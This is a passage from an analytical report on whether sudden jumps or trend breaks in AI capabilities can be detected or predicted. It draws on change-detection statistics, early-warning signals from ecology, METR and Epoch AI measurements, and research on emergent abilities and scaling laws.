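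The time horizon is also an uneven scale. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task was for AI. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If AI ability improved at a constant rate, the time horizon would grow faster as it passed through the 2-to-30-minute range and slow down afterwards, and an analyst could mistake these changes for two trend breaks.

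Measurement errors are probably not independent either. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families of related tasks, and every model attempts the same tasks. An unrepresentative family can raise or lower the scores of several models in a row, and this may look like a lasting change. Correlated errors can greatly increase the delay. In the recession example, if the correlation between one quarter's deviation and the next were 0.5, each quarter would provide a third as much information, and the minimum delay would be about ten quarters.

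A burst of progress may also fade, and as the series returns to its old behaviour, each new measurement carries less information about the change. Liang and colleagues show that their method still works if this information shrinks more slowly than 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of measurements since the change, but that detection becomes extremely slow if it shrinks as fast as 1/*n*.

### What one past break says about the base rate

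Someone who wants to forecast the next trend break, rather than detect it, needs to know how often breaks happen. One break in six years suggests a rate of about 0.17 a year, but if breaks occur at random at a constant rate, the 90 percent interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.8 a year. At the lowest rate in that range, there would be only a 5 percent chance of seeing any break in six years, and at the highest, only a 5 percent chance of seeing one or none.

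The chance of a break in the coming year could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 55 percent. At the low end of that range, about 7 percent of warnings from the hypothetical forecaster in the earlier scoring table would come true, compared with about 92 percent at the high end. The same base-rate calculation for twelve US recessions gives a narrower range of 0.11 to 0.30 recessions a year.

The one break in the record is debatable. Ho and colleagues dated it to April 2024, after which capabilities improved 1.95 times as fast, just below their own cut-off of 2. If it doesn't count, the record contains no breaks, and any rate up to about 0.5 breaks a year remains plausible.

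### Precursors of a tipping point

Some systems change before a sudden transition. A lake can absorb pollution for years with little visible effect and then suddenly turn murky. Near such a tipping point, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, a pattern scientists call critical slowing down.

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, use a standard equation for this kind of tipping point:

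rate of change of x = r − x²

While *r* is positive, the system rests at x = √r, and a small disturbance fades at the rate 2√r. If outside conditions slowly reduce *r* from 1 to 0.01, recovery becomes ten times slower, although the system still appears stable. When *r* falls below zero, the resting point disappears and *x* collapses.

Researchers can sometimes measure recovery directly by disturbing the system slightly. Otherwise they look for its effects in ordinary data. Slow recovery makes each measurement more like the one before, and the effects of successive shocks accumulate. If ρ is the correlation between successive measurements, then

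variance of x = variance of the shocks ÷ (1 − ρ²)

As ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance becomes about four times as large, even if the shocks are no bigger than before.

Good experimental evidence supports these precursors. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), ecologists gradually added top predators to a lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. The warning signs appeared more than a year before the lake's food web had finished changing.

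But the precursors appear only if the system approaches its tipping point gradually. Boettiger and Hastings describe three kinds of transition that give no such warning: those caused by an outside shock, those caused by a chance fluctuation, and those in which conditions change too quickly for a trend to show. Even a true signal may not be followed by a transition, because a system near a tipping point can return to its original state, as *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* points out.

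Measuring variance and correlation takes a lot of data. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* estimates how much is needed for a system of ocean currents. With a 50-year window of data, an analyst could detect rising variance only after the currents had moved part of the way to the tipping point. Detecting rising correlation at that stage would take about 75 years of data. Very close to the tipping point, random fluctuations would on average push the currents past it before a full window of new data had accumulated.

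### How reliable the precursors are

Boettiger and Hastings tested how well rising variance distinguishes systems heading for a tipping point from stable ones. They fitted a stable model and a deteriorating model to each of three data sets, simulated 500 series from each model, and checked how often they could tell which model a series came from. They compared the variance signal with a more demanding test based on which model makes the whole series more likely.

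| Data set | Measurements | Caught by variance | Caught by model test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| End of an ice age, from ice cores | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

All these hit rates allow false alarms in 5 percent of stable series, so the variance signal was no better than chance in the last two data sets. To catch 90 percent of the deteriorating water-flea populations, an analyst using variance would have to accept false alarms in 81 percent of the stable ones. The model test did much better, but the task was easy because every series came from one of the two models being compared. Its perfect score on the ice-core data does not mean it can predict when an ice age will end.

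Combining several signals can improve early warning. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* reports an experiment on living populations in which a sensitive threshold provided as much as 16 days' notice, but with more than 50 percent false positives. A stricter threshold reduced false positives to about 10 percent and still detected as many as 65 percent of collapses.

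Warning signals perform worse outside the laboratory. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) examined plant and animal plankton in nine lakes, 18 cases in all. They classified only four as tipping points of the kind the theory describes. Most warning signals did no better than chance. Signals that combined several species did slightly better, and a recent machine-learning method did poorly.

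### The prosecutor's fallacy

Researchers have often tested precursors on famous past collapses. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, show why this creates false confidence. They simulated 1,000 populations in constant conditions, so that none was approaching a tipping point. Over a long enough period, 266 still collapsed by chance. When they looked only at those 266, variance and correlation had often risen before the collapse, much as the theory predicts for a deteriorating system.

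The signals appeared because of how the cases were selected. A population collapses by chance only after several bad steps in a row move it far from its normal size, and such a run raises both variance and correlation. Yet when the supposed warning appeared, the population was still more likely to recover than to collapse. Treating the signal as evidence of a coming collapse repeats the mistake of a prosecutor who argues that a defendant must be guilty because few innocent people would match the evidence. In a large city, several innocent people may match it. A signal with a high hit rate can likewise have low precision, meaning that a large share of its alarms are false.

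Researchers looking for precursors of AI jumps need to include models that showed the same signs but then improved normally. Repeated experiments avoid the bias of studying only models that jumped, because researchers can count every run, including those without a jump.

It is also doubtful that the AI frontier has a tipping point of this kind. The theory describes one system that returns to a resting state after small disturbances. The best time horizon keeps rising instead, and each measurement comes from a different model. The scatter around the trend partly reflects which models companies chose to build and release, so more scatter need not mean slower recovery. The data are also limited. Nguyen and Fithian had 26 AI models, while Boettiger and Hastings had 40 measurements of their simulated population and still detected only a quarter of the deteriorating cases using variance. Precursors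 are more plausible within a single training run, where researchers can measure the same network thousands of times and repeat the run.

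## Jumps and trend breaks in measured AI progress

A forecaster without reliable warning signs has to start from how often jumps and trend breaks have happened. The record for AI covers only a few years, so researchers have also looked at older technologies.

### How often other technologies jumped

AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It found ten events that clearly put a measure at least 100 years ahead of its past trend, and five more that put a measure ahead by 10 to 100 years. Another 48 events beat the extrapolated trend by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too irregular for these jumps to seem remarkable.

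Some of the ten large jumps are hard to dispute. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about one mile. The size of other jumps depends on which curve is fitted to earlier progress. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

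The choice of measures also affects the count. Four of the ten large jumps are records for crossing the Atlantic: two telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight and the first intercontinental missile. The first cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, which made it much faster than a ship for short messages but slower for messages of more than about 1,400 words. The 37 trends are also not a random sample, since AI Impacts included some because people had suggested that they contained a jump. It describes much of the data as somewhat unreliable and says its methods involve many judgments.

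If the time horizon of AI models doubles every seven months, the survey's ten-year cut-off equals about 17 doublings. A model would have to go from five-hour tasks to tasks of about 700,000 hours, or more than 300 working years, to count as even a moderate jump. The survey therefore can't be used to estimate the odds of a jump worth one or two years of AI progress.

An earlier AI Impacts page called the base rate of large jumps "extremely low", based on about five verified examples. After a larger survey, the group concluded that jumps were more common than it had thought, though still not that common.

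The rate of progress changed fairly sharply in fifteen of the trends, and in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. AI Impacts calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern is confirmed, forecasters would have reason to expect faster progress after a jump.

Forecasters can sometimes predict a jump in one measure from steady growth in another. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. In the late 1950s, that was hundreds of years ahead of the trend in the speed of military deliveries. Someone who had followed the steady rise in rocket speeds could have seen the jump coming.

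### The 2024 trend break

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the method of Ho and colleagues. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looks for a trend break in the scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The analysts kept only the 17 models that set a new record and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. They tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint and chose the one with the smallest errors. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast. Resampling the data gave a 90 percent interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up, and an interval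 of March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

This is fairly good evidence of an acceleration. Two lines scored better than a single line in 80 to 90 percent of the resampled data sets, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra parameters. The Bayes factor was 5.7, so someone who began with even odds should now be about 85 percent confident in two lines over one. But Epoch AI didn't compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve, on which progress speeds up continuously, without a break at any particular date.

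Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, including exponential and hyperbolic ones, on four measures. The analysts fitted each curve to the early data and scored its predictions of later data, mainly over the following six months. On three measures (the index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests), the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and another to other models. Reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models, the combination AI Impacts had noticed in older technologies. Several other accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so the shape of the acceleration remains uncertain.

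The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on that kind of work. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real break could have gone unnoticed. Progress did accelerate on the other three measures, which consist mostly of programming and mathematics tasks that a computer can check and developers can easily train on.

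The first reasoning models came out on 12 September 2024, five months after the best-fitting breakpoint and a few weeks after the end of its 90 percent interval. A small jump could explain the mismatch. The fit uses two lines that must meet, so it cannot show a jump and places the breakpoint earlier instead. With Epoch AI's two slopes, a jump of about three points in September would put the breakpoint in April.

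OpenAI's o1-mini raised the record from 132.3 to 136.4, a jump that would be small by AI Impacts' formula. The gain equaled about six months of progress at 8.3 points a year, but it came sixteen weeks after the previous record, so it was only about two months ahead of trend. The faster trend that followed mattered much more, because it added about seven extra points every year.

### METR's time horizons

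METR's time horizon is the other widely used series. To estimate it, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(a × (log H − log t))

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for a task, *H* is the model's 50% time horizon and *a* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Understanding AI lists some values of *H*: about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025.

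The growth rate depends on which models and tasks the analyst includes. In the table, the yearly growth follows from the doubling time.

| Models | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | Original set | about 210 days | 3.3 times |
| From 2023 | Original set | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| From 2023 | Expanded set | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 and 2025 only | Original set | about 105 days | about 10 times |

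The middle two rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the expanded set of tasks. Starting the trend in 2023 instead of 2019 made estimated growth about 27 percent faster, and changing the tasks made it another 26 percent faster. The two sets of models overlap but aren't identical. The new tasks changed individual results much less. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, according to the LessWrong post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*.

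METR's original report mentioned that progress might have sped up in 2024. Only six data points supported this, and another LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, describes the suggestion as "pretty speculative" at the time. Results from 2025 models then confirmed it. Epoch AI dates the break in METR's series to October 2024 and puts the speed-up at 40 percent, which is later and smaller than the break in Epoch's own index. The delay in confirming the speed-up is about what change-detection theory predicts for a series this noisy, and a planner in late 2024 could not have relied on the new trend.

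### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

The clearest apparent jump in METR's series came in February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The estimated time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12. At one doubling every 131 days, Opus 4.6 should have reached about 8 hours, so it was about two and a half months ahead of the trend. Against the older trend of one doubling every 210 days, it was five or six months ahead.

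The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is consistent with anything from no improvement on Opus 4.5 to being more than a year ahead of the trend.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026) writes that the interval is wide mainly because the model had nearly reached the limit of what the test could measure. She notes that only 19 of the software tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time and 4 reliably. For many of the longest tasks, METR had also estimated the human working time instead of measuring it.

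Small errors in the measured success rate cause large errors in the estimated time horizon. METR estimated that Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on 12-hour tasks and 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 1 hour 10 minutes. On a curve through those two points, doubling the task length from 12 to 24 hours lowers the success rate only from 50 to 40 percent. If the measured success rate on long tasks is off by ten percentage points, the time horizon is off by a factor of about two, which is more than the whole apparent jump.

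The results at an 80 percent success rate are also evidence against a jump. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had held the record for two months, scored 55 minutes. Opus 4.6 improved on that by 27 percent, less than the 38 percent that the 131-day trend predicts over two months. Opus 4.6 was far ahead on one measure and unremarkable on a closely related one, as the first Atlantic cable was.

Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessors, and Cotra points to software projects from the same period, such as a working C compiler, that suggest the tests understated what AI agents could do. But the time horizon alone could not distinguish a jump from ordinary progress. The estimate supplied about 0.2 units of evidence for a jump, measured as in the previous section, compared with the 4.6 needed for an alarm.

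METR has since extended the test, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new version includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that needs judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Adding long tasks makes it possible to distinguish strong models again, but analysts could mistake the change of tasks for a change in progress.

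### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence for a second trend break comes from a single company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. That baseline begins a month before Epoch AI's breakpoint, so METR is comparing the current pace with a period when progress was already fast.

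Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached this estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

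The published estimate is based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR calculated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Allowing for this, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. If the earlier scores were too low, much of Anthropic's apparent acceleration could be a measurement error.

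Readers can't check most of the remaining evidence. METR says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", with the stated aim of withholding information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and to share its main conclusions. It says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full report might not have settled the matter. METR's guess that AI itself causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration is even harder for outsiders to assess.

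Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single step at one model, Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He considers that reading untenable once the company's internal models are included. Including them also raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

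A one-time step in AI capability and a lasting increase in the rate of progress have very different consequences for a forecaster. A company can produce a step by training a much larger model than usual, and progress may then return to its old rate. Outsiders who see only released models may need several more releases to tell whether the rate has changed.

Insiders can also be late to recognize a jump. METR published its estimate in November 2026, thirteen months after the date from which it measures the faster growth. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public report in August said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".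 The private version was less definite. It put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

### Shorter horizons on companies' own work

Some critics doubt that any of these measures describes real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the extrapolated time horizons with data OpenAI and Google published on their staff's use of AI. He converts scores on Epoch AI's index into predicted time horizons at an 80 percent success rate. For the same models, the predictions are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

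His conversion gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models as of 1 September 2026. He reports that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (that is, about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He attributes the gap to how researchers build benchmarks. They need tasks a computer can mark as passed or failed, and such tasks are tidier than most work inside a company.

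Part of the gap probably comes from converting index scores into time horizons. If the 80% time horizon had doubled every 131 days from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes in February, it would have been about three and a half hours by September. Either progress after February was much faster, or the conversion overstates the time horizon. But three and a half hours is about 17 times OpenAI's figure, so Naam has found a real difference between benchmarks and company work.

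Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks were impossible, which could matter a great deal at an 80 percent success rate. If nobody could have completed 15 percent of the tasks, an AI system would need to succeed at 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. A skilled employee might then have a short time horizon too. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing comparable figures, which is why he uses little or no data from it.

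A 12-minute time horizon can double as quickly as a 12-hour one, so the size of the gap between them doesn't show whether progress has sped up. Naam's evidence on growth is more relevant. He finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations had predicted. Four months of data from one company, about the length of a single doubling in METR's series, is not enough to establish a slower trend. Still, the finding suggests that forecasters should not assume a jump on a benchmark will cause an equal jump in useful work.

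### Whether progress is gradual

The public record mostly suggests that AI improves in many small steps. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch AI's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. The steps between leaders are smaller than in the days of GPT-4 but more frequent. Epoch AI also finds that the top score on the index rose in a straight line, by 14 points a year, after the first reasoning models appeared. On this evidence, competition produces a steady supply of slightly better models, and no developer gets far ahead.

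The argument against relying on this pattern is that AI may now be speeding up its own development. AI Impacts considered that argument before there was much data on it. A feedback loop could make growth so fast that people experienced it as a jump, though it would not strictly be one, since each step would be only a little faster than the last. The group was unconvinced, because feedback loops are common and very rarely become fast and lasting enough to dominate. It said it would take the argument more seriously if quantitative models of the loop implied very fast growth.

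Cotra attempts such a calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), a response to METR's assessment. She wrote it without having seen the redacted evidence. She treats AI capability as the product of computing power and research advances that use it more efficiently. If each normally provides half of the growth and computing power keeps growing as before, research advances have to come three times as fast to double the overall rate. Research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, the pace of research rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour.

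Cotra estimates from a range of such assumptions that, because each advance is harder to find than the last, AI must have multiplied the effective labour of Anthropic's researchers by four to nine, and by now perhaps by ten. Anthropic staff informally report a multiple of about twelve. She argues that the acceleration could compound very quickly if better AI keeps multiplying research labour.

The result is very sensitive to how much Anthropic's overall progress has sped up. If progress is 1.3 times as fast instead of twice as fast, which METR would not find surprising, the same steps give a labour increase of about 2.6 times. In her model, advances also keep getting harder to find, so research labour has to keep growing faster than before just to maintain the new pace. The acceleration compounds only if better AI adds labour more quickly than the remaining problems get harder, and one year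 of accelerated data from one company isn't enough to tell whether it does.

A series that covers several AI developers can clearly accelerate even if no single developer does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and an annualized 8 in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing by a factor of three to four a year, and Anthropic's by a factor of ten. As Anthropic became a larger share of the total, the total grew faster, even if neither company's growth rate rose. A series of record AI results can speed up in the same way when a faster-improving developer takes the lead.

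The base rate of trend breaks is therefore still uncertain. If the acceleration at Anthropic counts as a second break for the field, the estimated annual chance of a break rises from the earlier range of 1 to 55 percent to about 6 to 65 percent.

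## Experiments on predicting sudden abilities from smaller models

AI companies rarely train the same large model twice, so we can't learn from released models whether a jump would happen again under the same conditions. Researchers can test this with small models by training dozens of copies, changing the size or the training data, and counting how often an ability appears. They can also make a prediction from the smaller models alone and immediately check it against the larger ones.

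### Emergence and the scoring dispute

Researchers use the term "emergence" for the sudden appearance of an ability as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and concludes that nobody could predict it simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) got 1 percent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent.

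Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that such sharp curves come mostly from the scoring. A sum counts as right only if every digit is right. If a model gets each of *L* digits right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, then

P(whole answer right) = p^L

For four-digit answers, the three scores above correspond to 32, 53 and 95 percent of digits right. The middle model is about twice the size of the smallest, and the largest is 13 times the size of the middle one. Digit accuracy rose by about 19 points per doubling in size between the first two models and 11 points per doubling between the last two. Progress on this measure was slowing, and the apparent jump came from all-or-nothing scoring and the wide gap in size between the last two models.

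The earlier example of an agent with a twenty-step task used the same arithmetic. The table gives the results for ten and fifty steps.

| Each step right | Ten steps right | Fifty steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | almost never |
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets each step right half the time has about a 91 percent chance of failing every problem in a test of 100 ten-step problems, which would make the ability look absent. The test would need about 3,000 problems to have a 95 percent chance of recording at least one success.

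Schaeffer and colleagues checked their explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the sharp curves became smooth. When they added more test problems, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported Schaeffer's view that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable new abilities.

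### Why smooth scores do not settle the matter

The all-or-nothing result is often the one that matters. A program with one wrong line may not run at all, which leaves the customer little use for the correct lines. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about many practical and policy decisions.

A forecaster can try to predict a model's accuracy on each step, which improves smoothly, and then calculate how often it will complete the whole task, but small errors in the prediction become large errors in the result. If the forecast is 90 percent per step and the true rate is within three points of that, success on ten-step tasks could be anywhere from 25 to 48 percent. The calculation also assumes that a model's mistakes on different steps are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not really true. Suppose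 a model does half of its tasks perfectly and gets each step right 80 percent of the time on the rest. Its average step accuracy is still 90 percent, but it completes 55 percent of ten-step tasks instead of 35 percent. For some of the most important abilities, such as doing original research, nobody has a list of steps to score.

Some abilities still appear suddenly when researchers use smooth scores. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists French–English translation and modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders) among the exceptions. Snell and colleagues still saw emergence on two multiple-choice tests when they measured the probability a model gave to the right answer.

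A smooth score can also improve without any gain in ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives an example using the Brier score, summed here over four answer options. A model that is always certain of the first option averages 1.5 if the right answers are spread evenly across the options. A model that gives every option 25 percent scores 0.75, which is much better, but neither model has learned anything about the questions.

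Schaeffer's scoring explanation may account for most of the early examples of emergence, but not all of them. The clearest exception is in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024), which describes a retrieval task that a network cannot solve without a minimum number of layers.

### Predicting the onset by fine-tuning

If every existing model scores at chance on a task, forecasters have no trend to extend. Snell and colleagues get around this by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models begin to succeed at a lower level of general skill than models that see only a few examples in their prompt, and training on more examples lowers that level further. Researchers can measure how the level changes with the number of training examples, then extend the pattern to predict the level at which models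 will begin to succeed with only a few examples in an ordinary prompt.

Snell and colleagues measure general skill by pretraining loss, roughly how badly a model predicts the next token of ordinary text. For each task they fit

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

The score stays at its floor, *B*, until the loss falls below the onset, *E*. After that it rises at a rate set by *A*. The onset depends on *D*, the number of fine-tuning examples:

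E = k × (log D)^α + C

They fitted these equations to copies of an open 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its training, then checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The forecasts were based on models that used less computing power than the first model with the ability. The table shows the largest gap at which a forecast still succeeded. The last column is based on the illustrative assumption that a developer quadruples the computing power used for its largest model each year.

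| Test | Reach in training compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | 13 months |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 3.9 times | 12 months |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times | 6 months |

A year's warning would be very useful, but forecasters can predict much further ahead once an ability has appeared. Snell and colleagues cite an OpenAI forecast that extended to 1,000 times as much computing power, which would be about five years ahead at the same rate of growth.

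The results are also less precise than they look. A prediction counted as a success if it was within 0.1 of the true onset in loss. For Meta's Llama 2 models, Snell and colleagues equate a fall of 0.15 in loss with growth from 70 billion to 325 billion parameters, so an error of 0.1 would mean missing the onset by a factor of two or three in model size. Many of the errors were much smaller. The researchers also compared several formulas on the same four tests before choosing this one. In the recession research, rules that economists chose this way tended to be slower or less reliable on new data.

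Snell and colleagues made one forecast for a harder ability, solving the difficult programming problems in APPS. All the Llama 2 models failed almost completely on these problems. Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 billion to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion, so the forecast remains untested.

The forecast also applies only to models with the same training data. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of the open model trained on different text, and the second acquired the MMLU ability at a higher loss, meaning when it had less general skill. Their method predicted this order correctly, which would help a developer choose its training data. An outsider who doesn't know what data a company uses can't easily turn the prediction into a date.

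### Predicting from scores on other tests

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoid training altogether. They collected standard test scores for 77 models from 21 families and found that three underlying factors accounted for about 97 percent of the differences between models. They then estimated success on a new task as

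P(success) = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

Here S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's scores on the three factors, and the other letters are constants fitted to each task. GDP nowcasts use common factors in much the same way.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula mostly on 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. On four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, performance followed a smooth S-shaped curve. The formula could often predict where the curve would steepen from models that were only slightly better than chance. Predictions based on computing power alone were much worse, because some model families use computing power more efficiently than others. The formula also predicted GPT-4's results on two collections of agent tasks, although GPT-4 and Claude 2 were the only strong models in that test.

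The researchers published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The predictions for the four emergent tasks held up. This is better evidence than a test on old data, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit models that didn't exist yet.

But the formula converts one set of test scores into another. To predict what next year's model will do, a forecaster must either predict its standard test scores first or wait until the model exists, which makes the result closer to a nowcast. The method also needs a few models that do better than chance. If all of them score zero, a curve that rises soon fits the data as well as one that rises much later.

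### How often performance follows a predictable curve

Researchers who report a successful prediction have usually chosen the tasks themselves, so their results don't show how common predictable tasks are. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the rest, performance worsened as models improved, rose and fell, varied too much to predict, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

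So not all of the remaining 61 percent are jumps, but extending a simple curve would have been unreliable for all of them. Results also depended on the experimental set-up. Two research groups had used ten of the same tasks, and three of those showed different trends in the two studies. On CommonsenseQA, the performance of one group's models followed a clean curve, while that of the other's rose and fell. The groups had used different numbers of answer choices, among other details. Lourie and colleagues note that better methods might make more tasks predictable.

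Forecasters can also make the opposite error and mistake a plateau for a permanent limit. Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, tested two older model families on mathematics questions from MMLU. Accuracy stayed at 19 to 20 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, while model size grew 240-fold and the loss fell by 31 percent. Models with different training now do far better on such questions, so the plateau was limited to those two families and did not apply to language models in general.

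Pretraining loss is more regular than performance on particular tasks. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that loss follows a predictable curve in models with as few as 4 million parameters. To see the curve clearly, they had to try 256 combinations of training settings at each size, and with only 4 they saw no curve. They also cite evidence that models with the same loss and the same training data have the same abilities, even when nobody could have predicted those abilities. A developer may therefore know quite accurately how well its next model will predict text without knowing what else the model will be able to do.

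### The same training with different random starts

A neural network starts as a set of random numbers, and researchers usually train only one network of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained small networks on addition from 200 different random starts at each size. They trained the networks on numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

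At many network sizes, the runs split into one group that could do the longer sums and another that mostly failed. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly steadily, but the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained one network of each size could therefore see either a smooth curve or a jump, depending on luck. The two groups remained distinct when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, so Schaeffer's explanation that such scores make gradual progress look sudden doesn't account for the split.

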